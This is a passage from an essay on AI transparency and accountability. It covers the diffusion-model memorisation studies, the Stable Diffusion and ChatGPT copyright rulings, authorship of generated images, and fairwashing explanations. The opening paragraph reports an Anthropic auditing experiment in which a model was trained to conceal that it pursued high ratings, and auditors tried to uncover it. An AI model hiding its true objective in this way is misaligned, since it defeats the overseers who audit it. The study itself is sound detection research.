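An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of the difference. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to hide that it was seeking high ratings, the same goal as in Lindsey and colleagues' soup example. Four teams tried to discover what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data all succeeded, and the team that could only send prompts failed. One failure is weak evidence. Because that team lacked both the weights and the data, the result also doesn't show which mattered more.

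Open data can also reveal problems that nobody would find by studying the model. In December 2023, David Thiel of Stanford University reported that LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training images, contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version about eight months later. A company that keeps its dataset secret avoids this embarrassment but prevents outsiders from finding such material. However, openness had also made the links available to anyone who downloaded the dataset.

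An audit of a model's weights may miss a harm caused by a filter or a hidden instruction. To judge a product, an auditor needs access to these components and a record of when the company changed them.

### Does an image generator contain copies?

Copyright disputes over Stable Diffusion raise the question of how much an explanation of the model's mechanism can help a court. In January 2023, Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt in California. In their complaint, they called Stable Diffusion a "collage tool" that stores compressed copies of the training pictures and recombines them.

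The artists' lawyers knew about denoising, even though their claim sounds like a common misconception about image generators. They described the process on their case website and argued that learning to rebuild pictures out of noise is a way of storing them, much as a JPEG file stores a photograph. The dispute is therefore about what the weights contain after training, which a correct account of how images are generated doesn't settle.

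Lee and colleagues left training out of Diffusion Explainer. Its users see a random latent turn into an image of a rabbit without any search for existing pictures, which is good evidence that the model isn't making a collage in the ordinary sense. But a model that had memorised a photograph would go through the same steps to reproduce it.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion memorises its training images. They chose the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data and generated 500 images from each picture's caption. Different starting noise should lead to different images, so if many of the 500 were nearly identical, the model had probably memorised something. The researchers compared these images with the original pictures and found 94 near copies with a strict automatic measure and 109 by eye.

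Ninety-four out of 350,000 is about one in 3,700, and those 350,000 were the pictures most likely to be memorised. The rate for an average training picture must be far lower, although the experiment could have missed copies that need a different prompt. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) used a looser standard of similarity in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* and found that about 1.9 percent of the images they generated closely resembled a picture in a sample of the training data. Both teams took their prompts from training captions, so neither figure is the chance that an ordinary user gets a copy. Both also needed the training dataset, which was public. Nobody outside Midjourney could run the same comparison on its model without obtaining its training data.

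In October 2023, Judge William Orrick of the Californian court declined to accept the collage account as it stood. He dismissed most of the claims and told the artists to clarify what they meant by compressed copies and how the program used the training pictures. They amended their complaint, and in August 2024 he let them proceed with the claim that the model itself contains their works. He decided only that the claim was plausible enough for the parties to gather evidence on it.

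Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had a narrower case against Stability AI in London. During the trial, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that bringing the finished model into the country was like importing an infringing copy. In November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that software without physical form can count as an article under copyright law. But she found that Stable Diffusion's weights are not an infringing copy, because they do not store Getty's pictures. She also found limited trade mark infringement, because early versions sometimes produced images with Getty's watermarks.

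The judge did not have to decide whether Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's pictures, because Getty had not claimed that the weights contained them. The ruling therefore does not prove that the model contains no copies of anything. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the question of the infringing copy.

A week after the London ruling, a regional court in Munich reached a different result in a case about text. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The court held that the model's parameters contained the memorised lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. The decision was open to appeal. The two results differ partly because GEMA had argued memorisation and Getty had not, and partly because the courts applied different laws.

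| Source | Question it answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The artists' complaint | What do the artists accuse the developers of? | Storing compressed copies and recombining them |
| Diffusion Explainer | How does a prompt become a picture? | The model removes predicted noise from a random latent |
| Carlini and colleagues | Can the model reproduce particular training pictures? | Yes, but they found only about a hundred |
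| The London judgment | Are weights that store no copies an infringing copy in UK law? | No |
| The Munich judgment | Are memorised lyrics in a model a reproduction in German law? | Yes |

An artist can't learn from any of these sources whether a given picture copies hers. Besides searching the training data, a court's expert might have to recreate the picture, which requires the prompt, the seed and the model version. The company may be the only one that has kept them.

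### Who is the author of a generated picture?

The mechanism matters more to whether the user of an image generator can own the result. In guidance issued in March 2023, the US Copyright Office compared prompts to "instructions to a commissioned artist". On this view, because the machine determines how the request is carried out, someone who types a prompt is not the author of the image, just as a client who orders a painting is not its author.

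Mei (2024), in *Prompting the E-Brushes*, argues that the Copyright Office's guidance wrongly treats image generators as autonomous and random, when they follow a methodical process that ties the picture to the prompt. Mei also thinks the Office wrongly imagined a passive user who types a description and picks a favourite, while serious users adjust, edit and regenerate until the picture matches their idea. Jason Allen, one of Mei's examples, told the Office that he had entered at least 624 prompts for the picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair.

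A fixed seed makes the process repeatable, so Mei is right that it is not random in every sense. But repeatability does not give users control, because they cannot choose beforehand what a given seed will produce.

The Office could cite one of Mei's own demonstrations as evidence that the machine determines most of what appears in the picture. Mei asked ChatGPT for a picture of an American man and then for more and more American versions. Each time, the composition and the man's physique, age and even race changed too. Mei takes this to show how much work a consistent picture requires. The demonstration is also a poor test of the image model, because ChatGPT may have rewritten the prompt each time. Diffusion Explainer's two bunnies, which differ in style but not in pose, are a better example for Mei's case because they show that a user can control some features one at a time.

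In January 2025, after a longer study, the Copyright Office kept its view that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to be authors. It accepted that people can own what they add by drawing, editing or arranging. An explainer could help officials apply this rule by showing what a user controls by fixing the seed or uploading a sketch, but how much control makes someone an author is a legal question.

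### Seeing a system and holding someone to account

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm reached its decision. A company or government may keep the algorithm secret, people may lack the technical training to read it, or it may be so large and so unlike human reasoning that even experts with full access can't follow it. Interactive explainers address the lack of training. They can't reveal what Anthropic has redacted, and they do little to make a model with hundreds of thousands of active neurons per token understandable, even to experts.

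In *Seeing without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) doubt that looking inside a system makes anyone accountable for it, even if the view is clear. Disclosure achieves little if those who see a problem have no power to demand a change. It can expose people to harm, and a company can bury an important fact in a mass of documents. It also tends to leave individuals to study the information and protect themselves. They recommend examining the people, companies and rules around the software as well as the software itself.

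This criticism applies to official disclosure as much as to explainers. An illustrator who learns from an EU summary that a developer scraped her portfolio site still needs a legal right, a lawyer and a court, because facts alone will help her no more than they would have helped the Cumbrian sheep farmers.

Despite the critique, public understanding is still useful because judges and jurors have to decide between experts who disagree. Suppose a company's expert testifies that its model stores no pictures. A juror who knows only that images come out of noise may think this settles the case. If the juror also knows that models can memorise pictures that appear many times in their training data, they will want to know how often the plaintiff's picture appeared there. Orrick's order to the artists shows a judge needing an account of the mechanism before he could decide what to do with a claim.

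Some philosophers argue that people are owed explanations whether or not these improve decisions. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar holds that power over others must be legitimate, and that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine for themselves that it is. They can do so only if those in power can explain their decisions, including the part that computers play in them. Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases a similar duty on people's interest in defending themselves. An applicant can't challenge a rejection, or improve her next application, if she doesn't know what rules were applied to her.

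People accept medicines without knowing any pharmacology because they rely on a regulator. That reliance is reasonable only if the regulator can see the evidence and the public has some way to judge the regulator. For AI research at Anthropic, a parliamentary committee could not get the evidence.

Lazar's and Vredenburgh's arguments also support a different kind of explanation from the one most explainers give. A rejected applicant is owed the reasons for the decision and the name of whoever is responsible for it, and a description of attention heads would provide neither. Jurors and legislators need some knowledge of the mechanism, but perhaps not much. In the copyright cases, it would help them a lot to know that training and use are separate, and that a model can memorise some pictures without storing most of them.

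### Can an explanation take the place of disclosure?

A company might publish an attractive explanation of its model and let people assume it has been open about everything else. Some experiments make this worry plausible. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested an app that recommends meals. Some of the 30 participants got real explanations, and others got explanations that gave no actual reason. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. With about ten people per group, though, the study could easily have missed a difference.

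An explanation can also be designed to mislead. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues wrote a program that searches for simple rules that closely imitate an unfair model's decisions but look fairer. A company could show these rules to a customer or an inspector as an honest summary of the model. Disclosing the model itself would remedy this, because someone with access could compare its decisions with those of the rules on many cases.

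These studies concern explanations of individual decisions, and their subjects were not officials. There is no good evidence that a regulator, court or legislature has accepted an explainer instead of records it needed. The recent cases suggest the opposite, since Byrne's committee kept asking for the unredacted report after Anthropic had agreed with its conclusions, and Orrick sent the artists back to support their account of the model. Anthropic has published some of the most readable explanations of language models and has also given METR unusually deep access, so a company that publishes explanations does not necessarily withhold access.

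The risk is probably greater for people with less time and no power to demand documents. A developer could show a jury Diffusion Explainer, which is accurate, and leave the impression that nothing from the training pictures survives in the weights. The artists could just as accurately show one of the near copies that Carlini and colleagues extracted, and leave the impression that every output is a copy. Jurors would be less likely to be misled if they saw both, along with the number of pictures the researchers had tried.
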